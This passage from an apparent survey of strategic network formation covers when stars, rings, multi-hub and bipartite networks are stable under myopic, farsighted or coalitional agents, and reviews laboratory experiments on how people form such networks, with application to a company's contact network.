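Two agents in a ring can gain by rearranging their links, even though nobody in the ring is essential and everybody gets the same payoff. With twelve agents, each gets 11/2 = 5.5 before link costs. Two agents on opposite sides can link to each other and each drop one old link, which opens the ring into a line with the two of them in the middle. They then have to share the surplus from most of their own contacts with intermediaries, which lowers that part of each one's payoff from 5.5 to 3.04, but each also earns 4.45 as a broker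 between others. Each one's total rises to 7.49 before link costs, and those costs don't change because each has as many links as before.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo let any two agents add a link between them and drop others in one move. They prove that in large populations, the star is the only non-empty network that is a strict equilibrium. It is the only strict equilibrium for c between 1/6 and 1/2, while for c between 1/2 and 1/2 + (n − 2)/6 the empty network is also one. Below c = 1/6, two leaves gain by linking directly, because each then receives 1/2 of the surplus from their exchange instead of 1/3.

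The argument against the ring depends on A and B keeping their agreement. If B drops a link but A keeps both of its old links, A gets 11.01 before link costs and B only 4.09, which is less than B had in the ring. An agent who expects this will refuse the deal. Goyal and Vega-Redondo prove that a large enough ring is stable if agents make only deals that neither side would want to break. They argue that such a ring is still fragile, because if links occasionally disappear by chance, the agents may rearrange the resulting line into a star, which is robust.

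The balanced bipartite network is not stable under these payoffs if each side has at least three members. Any agent can cut a link without making any node essential, and because distance does not matter, the agent loses no benefit and saves c.

Another way to get several centres in the model is to limit how many links each agent may have. Goyal and Vega-Redondo sketch an argument, but not a proof, that the most likely outcome is then a ring of hubs that have used up all their links, each with its own leaves. With three hubs, this is a 3-star if the leaves are evenly divided, which the limit on links does not guarantee.

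### When only local brokerage pays

The star loses its advantage if agents' only indirect benefit comes from connecting their own contacts. In the model of Vallam and colleagues, an agent gets a direct benefit from each neighbour and a further benefit for connecting neighbours who are not linked to each other, but nothing from agents two steps away. Two leaves of a star therefore want to link whenever c is below the direct benefit, and leaves cut their links whenever c is above it.

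A balanced bipartite network suits these payoffs because no two neighbours of an agent are linked to each other. In the company's two sections of six, every employee connects 15 pairs of colleagues who are not linked to each other. In a star of the same 12 employees, the centre connects 55 such pairs and nobody else connects any. Vallam and colleagues prove that complete bipartite networks are pairwise stable under several combinations of costs and benefits. They also find that the balanced one is the only efficient network under many of these combinations, so the designer gives up no welfare to obtain it. For almost all parameter values, some stable network is efficient. For the rest, they prove that the best stable network achieves at least half of the maximum total welfare.

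Rules that look similar can lead to different networks. In Kleinberg and colleagues' *Strategic Network Formation with Structural Holes* (2008), agents benefit from connecting others who are two steps apart, but each link has a cost. Several agents may connect the same pair. Vallam and colleagues report that stable networks in this model vary widely in structure, so these payoffs alone would give a designer little control. In simulations by Buskens and van de Rijt, agents try to improve their positions among their immediate contacts. The most common stable networks spread the benefits evenly, and nobody keeps an advantage for long.

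But a star can be stable even when agents have only local information. Cabau and Tenev (2026), in *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception*, assume that each agent sees only the part of the network within a fixed number of steps of itself. Each agent's payoff is its share of all the essential brokerage it sees there, and links are free. The star is stable however far the agents can see. Stars in which some leaves are linked to each other are also stable, so a designer who wants to keep the leaves apart cannot rely on these payoffs alone. If agents cannot see the whole network, the centres of two separate stars also have no reason to link their groups, because each already sees itself as the only broker.

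### When agents look further ahead

Myopic agents accept a position without considering what it will later become. In a ten-node star with c = 0.7 and no rents, the centre gets 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, while each leaf gets 0.1 + 8 × 0.64 = 5.22. A node that foresaw this would try not to become the centre. When the third node arrives, each of the first two would prefer the newcomer to link to the other. If both refuse to link to the newcomer, the network stops growing and they get 0.1 each.

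This gives the designer a reason to pay rents. With myopic agents, rents only narrow the range of costs that lead to a star, but when agents are farsighted, a rent share above 0.084 makes the centre better off than the leaves. At γ = 0.1, the centre gets 5.51 and each leaf gets 4.71, so these agents have a reason to want the central position.

To model foresight, researchers let agents judge each change by the network it eventually leads to. A link forms if both ends prefer that final network to the current one, and disappears if either end does. Four agents at c = 0.2 can then move between the star and the circle in both directions:

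- From the circle A–B–C–D, agent D cuts both its links and waits. B now gets 1.20 and accepts D as a leaf to get 1.80. D ends up with 1.88 instead of the 1.84 it had in the circle.
- From the star around B, agent B cuts its link to D. D links to A and then to C, which completes the circle. B ends up with 1.84 instead of 1.80.

Both shapes are pairwise stable for myopic agents, but farsighted agents have a reason to leave either one. An entry fee does not prevent this, because everybody has already joined.

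Farsighted agents are less of a problem for the complete network. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2009), in *Farsightedly stable networks*, prove that if one network, compared with any other, makes some agents better off and none worse off, farsighted agents will form it. The complete network has this property when c is below 0.16, because a direct link is then worth more than any indirect connection, so no agent can get more in another network.

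The designer can get a similar guarantee for a star by having each connected group divide its value equally. Vannetelbosch, Grandjean and Mauleon (2009), in *Connections Among Farsighted Agents*, prove that farsighted agents then end up in the efficient networks exactly when the payoffs are "top convex", meaning that no smaller group can produce more per member than the whole population does in an efficient network. The connections model meets this condition whenever a star is efficient, because larger stars produce more per member. Farsighted agents can therefore build the star of ten even at c = 1, where the first two agents lose by linking, and the designer no longer has to subsidise the first link.

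*Allocating value among farsighted players in network formation* (2015) extends this result to agents who bargain over their shares, again for top convex payoffs. But in both cases the agents form efficient networks, so these results do not help a designer who wants a 2-star or a balanced bipartite network.

Patience weakens the designer's control in another way. Song and van der Schaar prove that agents who are patient enough, and who can monitor each other closely enough, can sustain any network that gives everyone a positive payoff. At c = 0.5, the company's star, 2-star and two-sided network all give everyone a positive payoff, so each target can last, but costs and fees no longer determine which one will form.

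Real agents may be neither fully myopic nor fully farsighted. *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019) cites experimental evidence that limited foresight may describe people best. A group that mixes myopic and farsighted agents may be the most awkward case for a designer. If the fourth agent to arrive is the only farsighted one, it may enter through a leaf to save on the entry fee, and a circle then forms instead of the star that myopic newcomers would have built.

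### When groups act together

A network is strongly stable if no group of agents can make some of its members better off and none of them worse off by changing links among themselves and cutting links to others. Strong stability is harder to satisfy than pairwise stability.

If there are no rents, the star is strongly stable at any c between 0.16 and 0.8. Each leaf has one link and is within two steps of everyone else, which is the best position available at these costs. The centre would gain by becoming a leaf, but nobody would agree to replace it. The complete network is also strongly stable when c is below 0.16, because everybody gets the largest possible payoff.

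The company's two-sided network is not strongly stable. At c = 0.25, each employee gets 6 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.64 = 6.50. If the twelve sat around a table and each linked only to the people two and three seats away on either side, everyone would have four links and could reach everyone else in at most two steps. This would raise each payoff to 6.68. No change to a single link leads there, so the two-sided network is still pairwise stable. Whether it lasts depends on whether twelve people can coordinate such a change. The circle of four, also a two-sided network, is strongly stable at c = 0.2, because moving to a star would require someone to accept the worse position at its centre.

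The 2-star of twelve agents withstands group changes at c = 0.5. Each centre gets 5.00 with six links and could get at most 4.66 with seven. A leaf gets 6.06 and could get at most 6.02 with three or more links. A leaf with two links would gain only if both were to centres, which would leave at least one centre worse off. The results on single links do not establish whether stars with three or more centres also withstand group changes.

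### When agents differ

Small differences in link costs between agents matter little if the target network forms over a range of costs. Without rents, a star still forms if every agent's cost lies between 0.16 and 0.8 and the entry factor is below 0.128, because each decision to add, refuse or cut a link has the same outcome as with equal costs. The same holds for the balanced bipartite network and the 2-star within their own ranges.

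Unequal costs can remove the need for an exact link cost in a k-star with three or more centres. If each link costs a centre 0.25 and a leaf 0.35, centres keep their links to each other and leaves do not link to each other, whatever the size of the network. A company could create this difference by giving the intended centres more time for contacts, but it would have to choose those centres in advance and would still have to arrange the base graph.

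Differences in how valuable nodes are as contacts can cause more trouble. Suppose three nodes form the line A–B–C and there is no entry fee. If A is worth more than 1.8 times as much to others as B or C, the fourth node joins A instead of B, the middle node. To avoid this, the designer can admit the most valuable node first or second, because the third node will then link to it and make it the centre.

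Galeotti studies differences between agents when benefits flow one way and distance does not matter. If link costs differ between agents but each agent's cost is the same for every partner, a connected strict equilibrium is still a circle. If the cost also depends on the partner, any network that connects everyone without a superfluous link is a strict equilibrium for some set of costs. In Galeotti's three-agent example, slightly lowering the cost of linking to agent 1 makes the network around agent 1 a strict equilibrium. The circle also remains an equilibrium, so the lower cost does not guarantee that the agents will form the new network.

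### When newcomers see only part of the network

In *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability*, each newcomer sees only a sample of agents and their neighbours, and forms a fixed number of links. Newcomers prefer agents with many links, but their choices are also partly random. If this randomness is weak, highly centralised networks form regardless of how many agents each newcomer samples. If it is strong, sampling fewer agents makes the distribution of links more unequal and raises the total payoff.

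This supports the star but does not directly test the sequential-entry model. Each newcomer's links are permanent, payoffs depend almost entirely on close contacts, and no entry fee discourages newcomers from joining through well-connected agents.

Limited sight would cause more difficulty for the other targets. After its first link, a newcomer to a two-sided network still needs links to people three steps away. If members can see only two steps, the newcomer and these people cannot find each other, and the network remains unfinished. In a 2-star, a newcomer who meets a leaf sees that leaf's centre but not the other one, so it cannot tell which centre has fewer leaves. The administrator could solve both problems by giving newcomers a list of members and their contacts.

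### When the designer chooses how agents learn

If the agents are devices, such as sensors, the designer can program how they respond to experience. In *Efficient Network Formation by Distributed Reinforcement*, Chasparis and Shamma (2008) design a rule for agents that do not know the network. Each agent chooses its links at random and, after every round, raises the probability of the choice it just made in proportion to the payoff. Choices with higher payoffs therefore become more frequent. Throughout, agents also experiment at random a small amount of the time.

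Benefits flow one way in this model. With three agents, no decay and a link cost of 0.5, the basic rule can lead to the efficient circle with three links or to an inefficient network with four, in which agent 1 has links to and from both others. To remove the inefficient outcome, Chasparis and Shamma also let agents respond to recent trends. If an agent has lately become more likely to choose certain links, the rule makes those links more likely still. A coefficient sets the strength of this effect.

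The coefficient must lie between 2/3 and about 3/2. Below that range, the inefficient network may survive, and above it, the circle becomes unstable too. In a simulation with a coefficient of 1, agents who started near the inefficient network moved to the circle. For twelve agents at the same link cost, the formulas give a much narrower range, from about 0.095 to 0.15.

Within this range, the agents have zero probability of settling on an inefficient equilibrium and a positive probability of settling on the circle, though Chasparis and Shamma do not prove that they always reach it. Their rule selects networks by efficiency, and they do not test it on two-sided networks or networks with several centres. A designer who wanted one of those networks would first need payoffs that make it an equilibrium, and then a coefficient that destabilises every equilibrium except the target.

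## Do people in experiments build the predicted networks?

People in laboratory experiments often build a star if one player is worth more to the others or if the centre earns a reward. Identical players seldom agree on who should be the centre. No published experiment appears to have tested Dhamal and Narahari's entry conditions on people, so the evidence concerns separate parts of their model, such as ordered moves, mutual consent and myopic choice. Most of the experiments also use one-sided links, which players can form alone and at their own expense.

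### Identical players and marked-out players

*In search of stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2005) reports an experiment in which 234 people played 30 rounds in groups of six. In each round, all players chose their links at the same time and then saw the resulting network. A link cost 24 points. Reaching another player was worth 16 points at distance one, 12 at distance two and 9 at distance three. With identical players, the only equilibria are the empty network and stars whose leaves pay for the links.

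Seven groups of identical players formed 210 networks over the 30 rounds, and none was an equilibrium. Each of the other groups had one player with a link cost of only 7, one player worth twice as much to the others, or one of each. In some of these groups everybody knew who the special players were, while in others they knew only that such players existed. The table gives the results for the last five rounds.

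| Group | Stars | Stars, or one link away from a star |
|---|---|---|
| Identical players | 2 of 35 | 11 of 35 |
| One low-cost player, known | 5 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| One low-cost player, hidden | 8 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| One high-value player, known | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| One high-value player, hidden | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| One of each, known | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each, hidden | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

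Including a high-value player made stars common, but giving one player cheaper links did little to encourage them. Even with a high-value player, stars took time to develop. In the first five rounds, no treatment produced stars in more than a quarter of cases.

The payoffs may explain why value matters more than cost. In a star of identical players, the centre gets 80 points per round and each leaf only 40. If the centre is the high-value player, the centre still gets 80, but each leaf gets 56. The leaves then know whom to link to, and they give up less by not being at the centre. Goeree and colleagues also found that players were generally more likely to change their links after earning less than others, but this effect disappeared in groups whose only special player was a high-value one.

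With a low-cost player, the star with the largest total payoff is one in which that player pays for all the links. The centre gets 45 points and each leaf 64. But the centre can drop a link and wait for the leaf to restore it at the leaf's expense. Until then, the centre loses only 9 points, while the leaf loses all 64. Goeree and colleagues think this temptation kept the networks unstable. In the last five rounds, two or three of the six players changed their links each round, compared with fewer than one in groups with a high-value player.

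This suggests that a company may fail to create a centre by giving one employee more time for contacts. The extra time lowers that employee's link cost but does not make the employee more valuable to others. Giving the same employee information that everybody needs may work better. The centre would be less tempted to shift costs to the leaves if links needed mutual consent and both ends paid, because a leaf could not restore a link alone.

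According to Goeree and colleagues, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had already observed the difficulty with identical players in groups of four. The groups did not settle on a star, but they did settle on the predicted circle when benefits flowed only to the player who paid for a link. Everyone in that circle makes one link and earns the same, so nobody has to accept an unusual position.

### Paying the centre

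A reward can make the central position attractive even if players are nearly identical. Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2013), in *Superstars Need Social Benefits*, studied 156 people in fixed groups of four or eight for 50 rounds. Each player could buy units of a good, such as information, and could link to others to use what they had bought. A link cost 20 points, and a unit cost between 22 and 29, depending on the player. In some groups, players received 12 points for every link others made to them.

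One equilibrium is a star whose centre buys two units and whose leaves buy nothing. Without the reward, a centre who pays 25 per unit gets 30 points and each leaf gets 60. With the reward, the same centre gets 66 in a group of four and 114 in a group of eight, while the leaves still get 60. The reward doesn't change which networks are equilibria of a single round, because no player controls how many links others make to them.

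The reward nevertheless had a large effect. In the last ten rounds, groups with the reward formed one of the predicted patterns of links in 75% of cases with four players and 72% with eight. Without it, the figures were 31% and 25%. The predicted patterns include stars and networks with two hubs.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues counted a group as settled if it kept exactly the same network for more than five rounds. Eleven of the 14 groups with the reward settled, all of them on stars, compared with 3 of 13 groups without it. Four of the six groups of eight with the reward settled on a star whose centre bought more than two units. This raised the total payoff, since a third unit costs at most 29 points but gives each of the eight players another 10. Several players had competed for the central position by buying many units early. In the last ten rounds, however, the predicted patterns became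 less common in these groups.

These results suggest that people care how their payoff compares with those of others, which gives a designer a reason to pay the centre. The model with myopic agents does not include this reason. Where links need mutual consent, the designer should reward only the centre, because a leaf that earned something for accepting a link from another leaf would have less reason to refuse it.

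Restricting players' choices may also help. *Growing Stars* (Rong and Houser, 2015) studies a similar game in which each of four players either buys the good or does not. Citing an earlier draft of that paper, van Leeuwen and colleagues report that only about 13% of networks in the basic version were equilibria and that restricting players' choices led to more stars.

### Groups of ten and fifty

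Identical players can get closer to a star if they can respond to each other at any time. In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) let people add and drop one-sided links continuously for six minutes, with the last five counting for payment. Four groups of ten and four groups of fifty each played five paid games. In a star whose leaves pay for the links, the centre would earn 91 points and each leaf 64 in a group of ten, or 451 and 308 in a group of fifty.

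During the last 30 seconds, groups of ten achieved 88% of the largest possible total payoff on average, and groups of fifty achieved 81%. Their networks were much further from a star than you would expect from these payoffs. Turning them into stars would have taken, on average, about 5 link additions and deletions in the groups of ten and about 45 in the groups of fifty, compared with 49 for a group of fifty with no links at all.

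The larger networks may be good enough for a designer who wants short distances, since connected players were on average 2.8 steps apart, compared with just under two in a star. These networks would not suit a company that wants one person to check all news.

These groups did better than those in Goeree and colleagues' experiment, but both the timing and the payoffs were different. The centre of the star earned only about 40% more than a leaf, rather than twice as much. The results therefore do not show how much each change helped.

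In the groups of fifty, a few players made a very large number of links early on to attract others, then gradually dropped them. Competing for the centre in this way lost them many points. The best-connected player earned about −60 points on average, while a player without any links would have earned 10.

Increasing group size hurt performance more when benefits flowed only one way and the predicted network was a circle. Groups of ten achieved 91% of the largest possible total, but groups of fifty achieved only 37%, mainly because many players could not reach each other. Choi and colleagues suggest that starting with a small group and gradually adding players might help large groups coordinate, but they leave this for future experiments.

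### Does it help to act in order?

Entering one at a time would plausibly help identical people form a star, but this is an inference from the experiments rather than a result. When six identical players choose at once, any of them could be the centre. If they enter one at a time, each newcomer after the third only has to link to the player with the most links.

Experiments in which players only take turns give little support to this idea. In one version of Rong and Houser's game, players decided in sequence. The theory predicts a star with the first player at the centre, but Charroin (2016) reports in *The effect of sequentiality and heterogeneity in network formation games* that deciding in sequence did not make stars more frequent.

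In Charroin's own experiment, players also chose one-sided links in turn, after seeing the earlier choices. Payoffs did not depend on distance, so any network that connected everybody without an unnecessary link had the largest total payoff. If all players care only about their own payoffs and look ahead, the early ones make no links and the last one pays to link to everybody, which forms a star. Players instead tended to make one link each. Taking turns led to stable and efficient networks, but players used the order to share the costs fairly rather than to build the predicted star.

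Charroin also compared several ways of singling out one player. A player who was worth more to the others attracted more links, whether selected by chance or by performance in an earlier task. A player whom the group ranked highest on personal attributes, but who was worth no more to them, attracted no more links than anyone else. A title alone may therefore not be enough to make an employee the centre of a network.

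Taking turns still differs from joining a settled network. *Vying for dominance* (Neligh, 2020) comes closer to the entry process by letting players enter a growing network at different times. In theory, players who enter at certain times should make more links than is immediately best for them, in the hope that later arrivals will link to them. The players did this, but earlier than the theory predicts. Neligh reports in *Essays on Network Formation and Attention* that a model in which people differ in risk aversion best fits these departures from the theory.

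A newcomer who has linked to the centre of a star could disrupt it by offering links to several leaves in the hope of becoming a second hub. Mutual consent gives some protection because myopic leaves would refuse, but a leaf that expected to benefit later might agree.

The designer could combine ordered entry with a clear candidate for the centre, for example by admitting the most valuable person first. The experiments on high-value players suggest this is more promising than relying on order alone. None of these experiments combines one-by-one entry, mutual consent and an entry fee, so they cannot show how often this design would succeed.

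### When both players must agree

*The Strategic Formation of Networks* (Carrillo and Gaduh, 2012) tested pairwise stability directly. Groups of six started without links, and in each turn a computer divided the players into three pairs. An unlinked pair could form a link if both players proposed it, and either player in a linked pair could remove the link. A game lasted at least 12 turns unless all players were satisfied earlier, and each turn after the twelfth had a 20% chance of being the last.

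Each link cost both players 15 tokens. A player's benefit depended only on the number of people in their connected group. Carrillo and Gaduh chose four sets of benefits and observed 32 games with each.

| Stable networks | Games that ended in one | Games with no change in the last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7 of 32 |
| The empty network, or five connected players and one outsider | 17 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
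| Three pairs | 15 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Two lines of three | 10 of 32 | 18 of 32 |

Networks settled more often when a stable one existed, but even then, half or more of the games could end in a different network. Only 10 of the 128 games ended in an efficient network, so pairwise stability predicted the outcomes better than efficiency did.

The difference between the last two rows is relevant to the problem of who becomes the centre. With three pairs, everybody earns 14 tokens. In a line of three, the two ends earn 21 each, but the middle player, who has two links, earns only 6. Carrillo and Gaduh suggest that middle players may change their links in the hope that somebody else will take over the middle position.

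Without rents, the centre of the company's star would face a similar choice, because it would earn less than the leaves. A myopic centre accepts this, but a person might refuse further links or try to hand over the role. A small rent share that evens out the payoffs may therefore be worth paying, even though the conditions for myopic agents do not require it.

### How far ahead do people look?

Carrillo and Gaduh also checked whether each decision was myopically rational, meaning that it gave the player at least as high an immediate payoff as the alternative. The table shows how often players made the myopically rational choice, depending on what that choice was.

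| Myopically rational choice | Turns 1–6 | Turns 7–12 | Turns 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a link | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Keep a link | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Stay unlinked | 66% | 84% | 92% |
| Remove a link | 37% | 39% | 57% |
| All decisions | 74% | 82% | 89% |

People behaved more myopically as the end approached, when they had less time to benefit from accepting a temporary loss. They were also much better at forming and keeping useful links than at removing harmful ones. This may be because a player can remove a link at any later turn without anyone's consent, so there is little hurry.

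This pattern probably makes some target networks easier to form than others. A complete network requires people only to add links and keep them. A star also requires the leaves to stay unlinked to each other, and people made the wrong decision one time in three in such situations during the first six turns. An unwanted link forms only if the people at both ends make a mistake, but they may then be slow to cut it. Recovery from a disturbance may therefore take longer than in Dhamal and Narahari's simulations, where nodes always make their best change.

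Some early departures from myopic choice were deliberate and useful. In the treatment with several stable networks, the first two players to link lost 5 tokens each, so myopic players would never have left the empty network, but none of the 32 games ended there. Fourteen ended in a line of five, the only stable network that has links and leaves no player with a loss. To reach it, players had to accept links against their immediate interest at least three times. Carrillo and Gaduh report that many games in an earlier experiment by Katinka Pantz also reached the network predicted for forward-looking players.

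This suggests that a network can form even when the link cost is above b1, because people who expect others to follow might accept the initial loss. Participants in the experiment could also revise their choices for at least 12 turns, so they risked less than someone joining a real organisation would.

More than half of the players in Carrillo and Gaduh's experiment behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They became more myopic toward the end, but made non-myopic choices when these could lead to a better stable network. About a quarter played poorly throughout, and the rest seemed to experiment until the stage when the game could end at any time.

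Myopic choice is also less common in large groups. In Choi and colleagues' experiment with benefits that flow both ways, 68% of players in groups of ten had the links that were best for them given everyone else's, compared with 54% in groups of fifty. A simulation reproduced the main features of the observed networks by having players usually make the best immediate change, but sometimes choose at random or link to the best-connected player. A designer can therefore reasonably use myopia to approximate average behaviour, but not to guarantee that every link will be the intended one.

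### The starting network and group loyalty

The starting network can have lasting effects on people as well as on simulated agents. In *Social Identity in Network Formation*, Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024) created societies of twelve people, each divided into two groups of six by taste in music. The members of each group chatted online to strengthen their shared identity. Everyone then played 25 rounds of a public goods game with their network neighbours, in which payoffs depended on the contributions and the number of neighbours. Both people had to agree to form a link, but either could end it.

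Societies that started with links only within the two groups remained more segregated throughout than those that started with links only between them. This supports the idea of arranging a base graph, although Chen and colleagues used different payoffs from those in the entry model and did not aim for a particular final network.

The results are less encouraging for the balanced bipartite network, because participants preferred to invite members of their own group. This preference weakened over time but did not disappear.

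More opportunities to change links made the networks more segregated. When each pair had an 80% chance per round of being allowed to change its link, people tended to drop members of the other group. At 30%, they tended to drop people from either group who contributed little. A company that wants its two sections to work together might therefore do better to assign the first contacts across sections and let people change them only occasionally.
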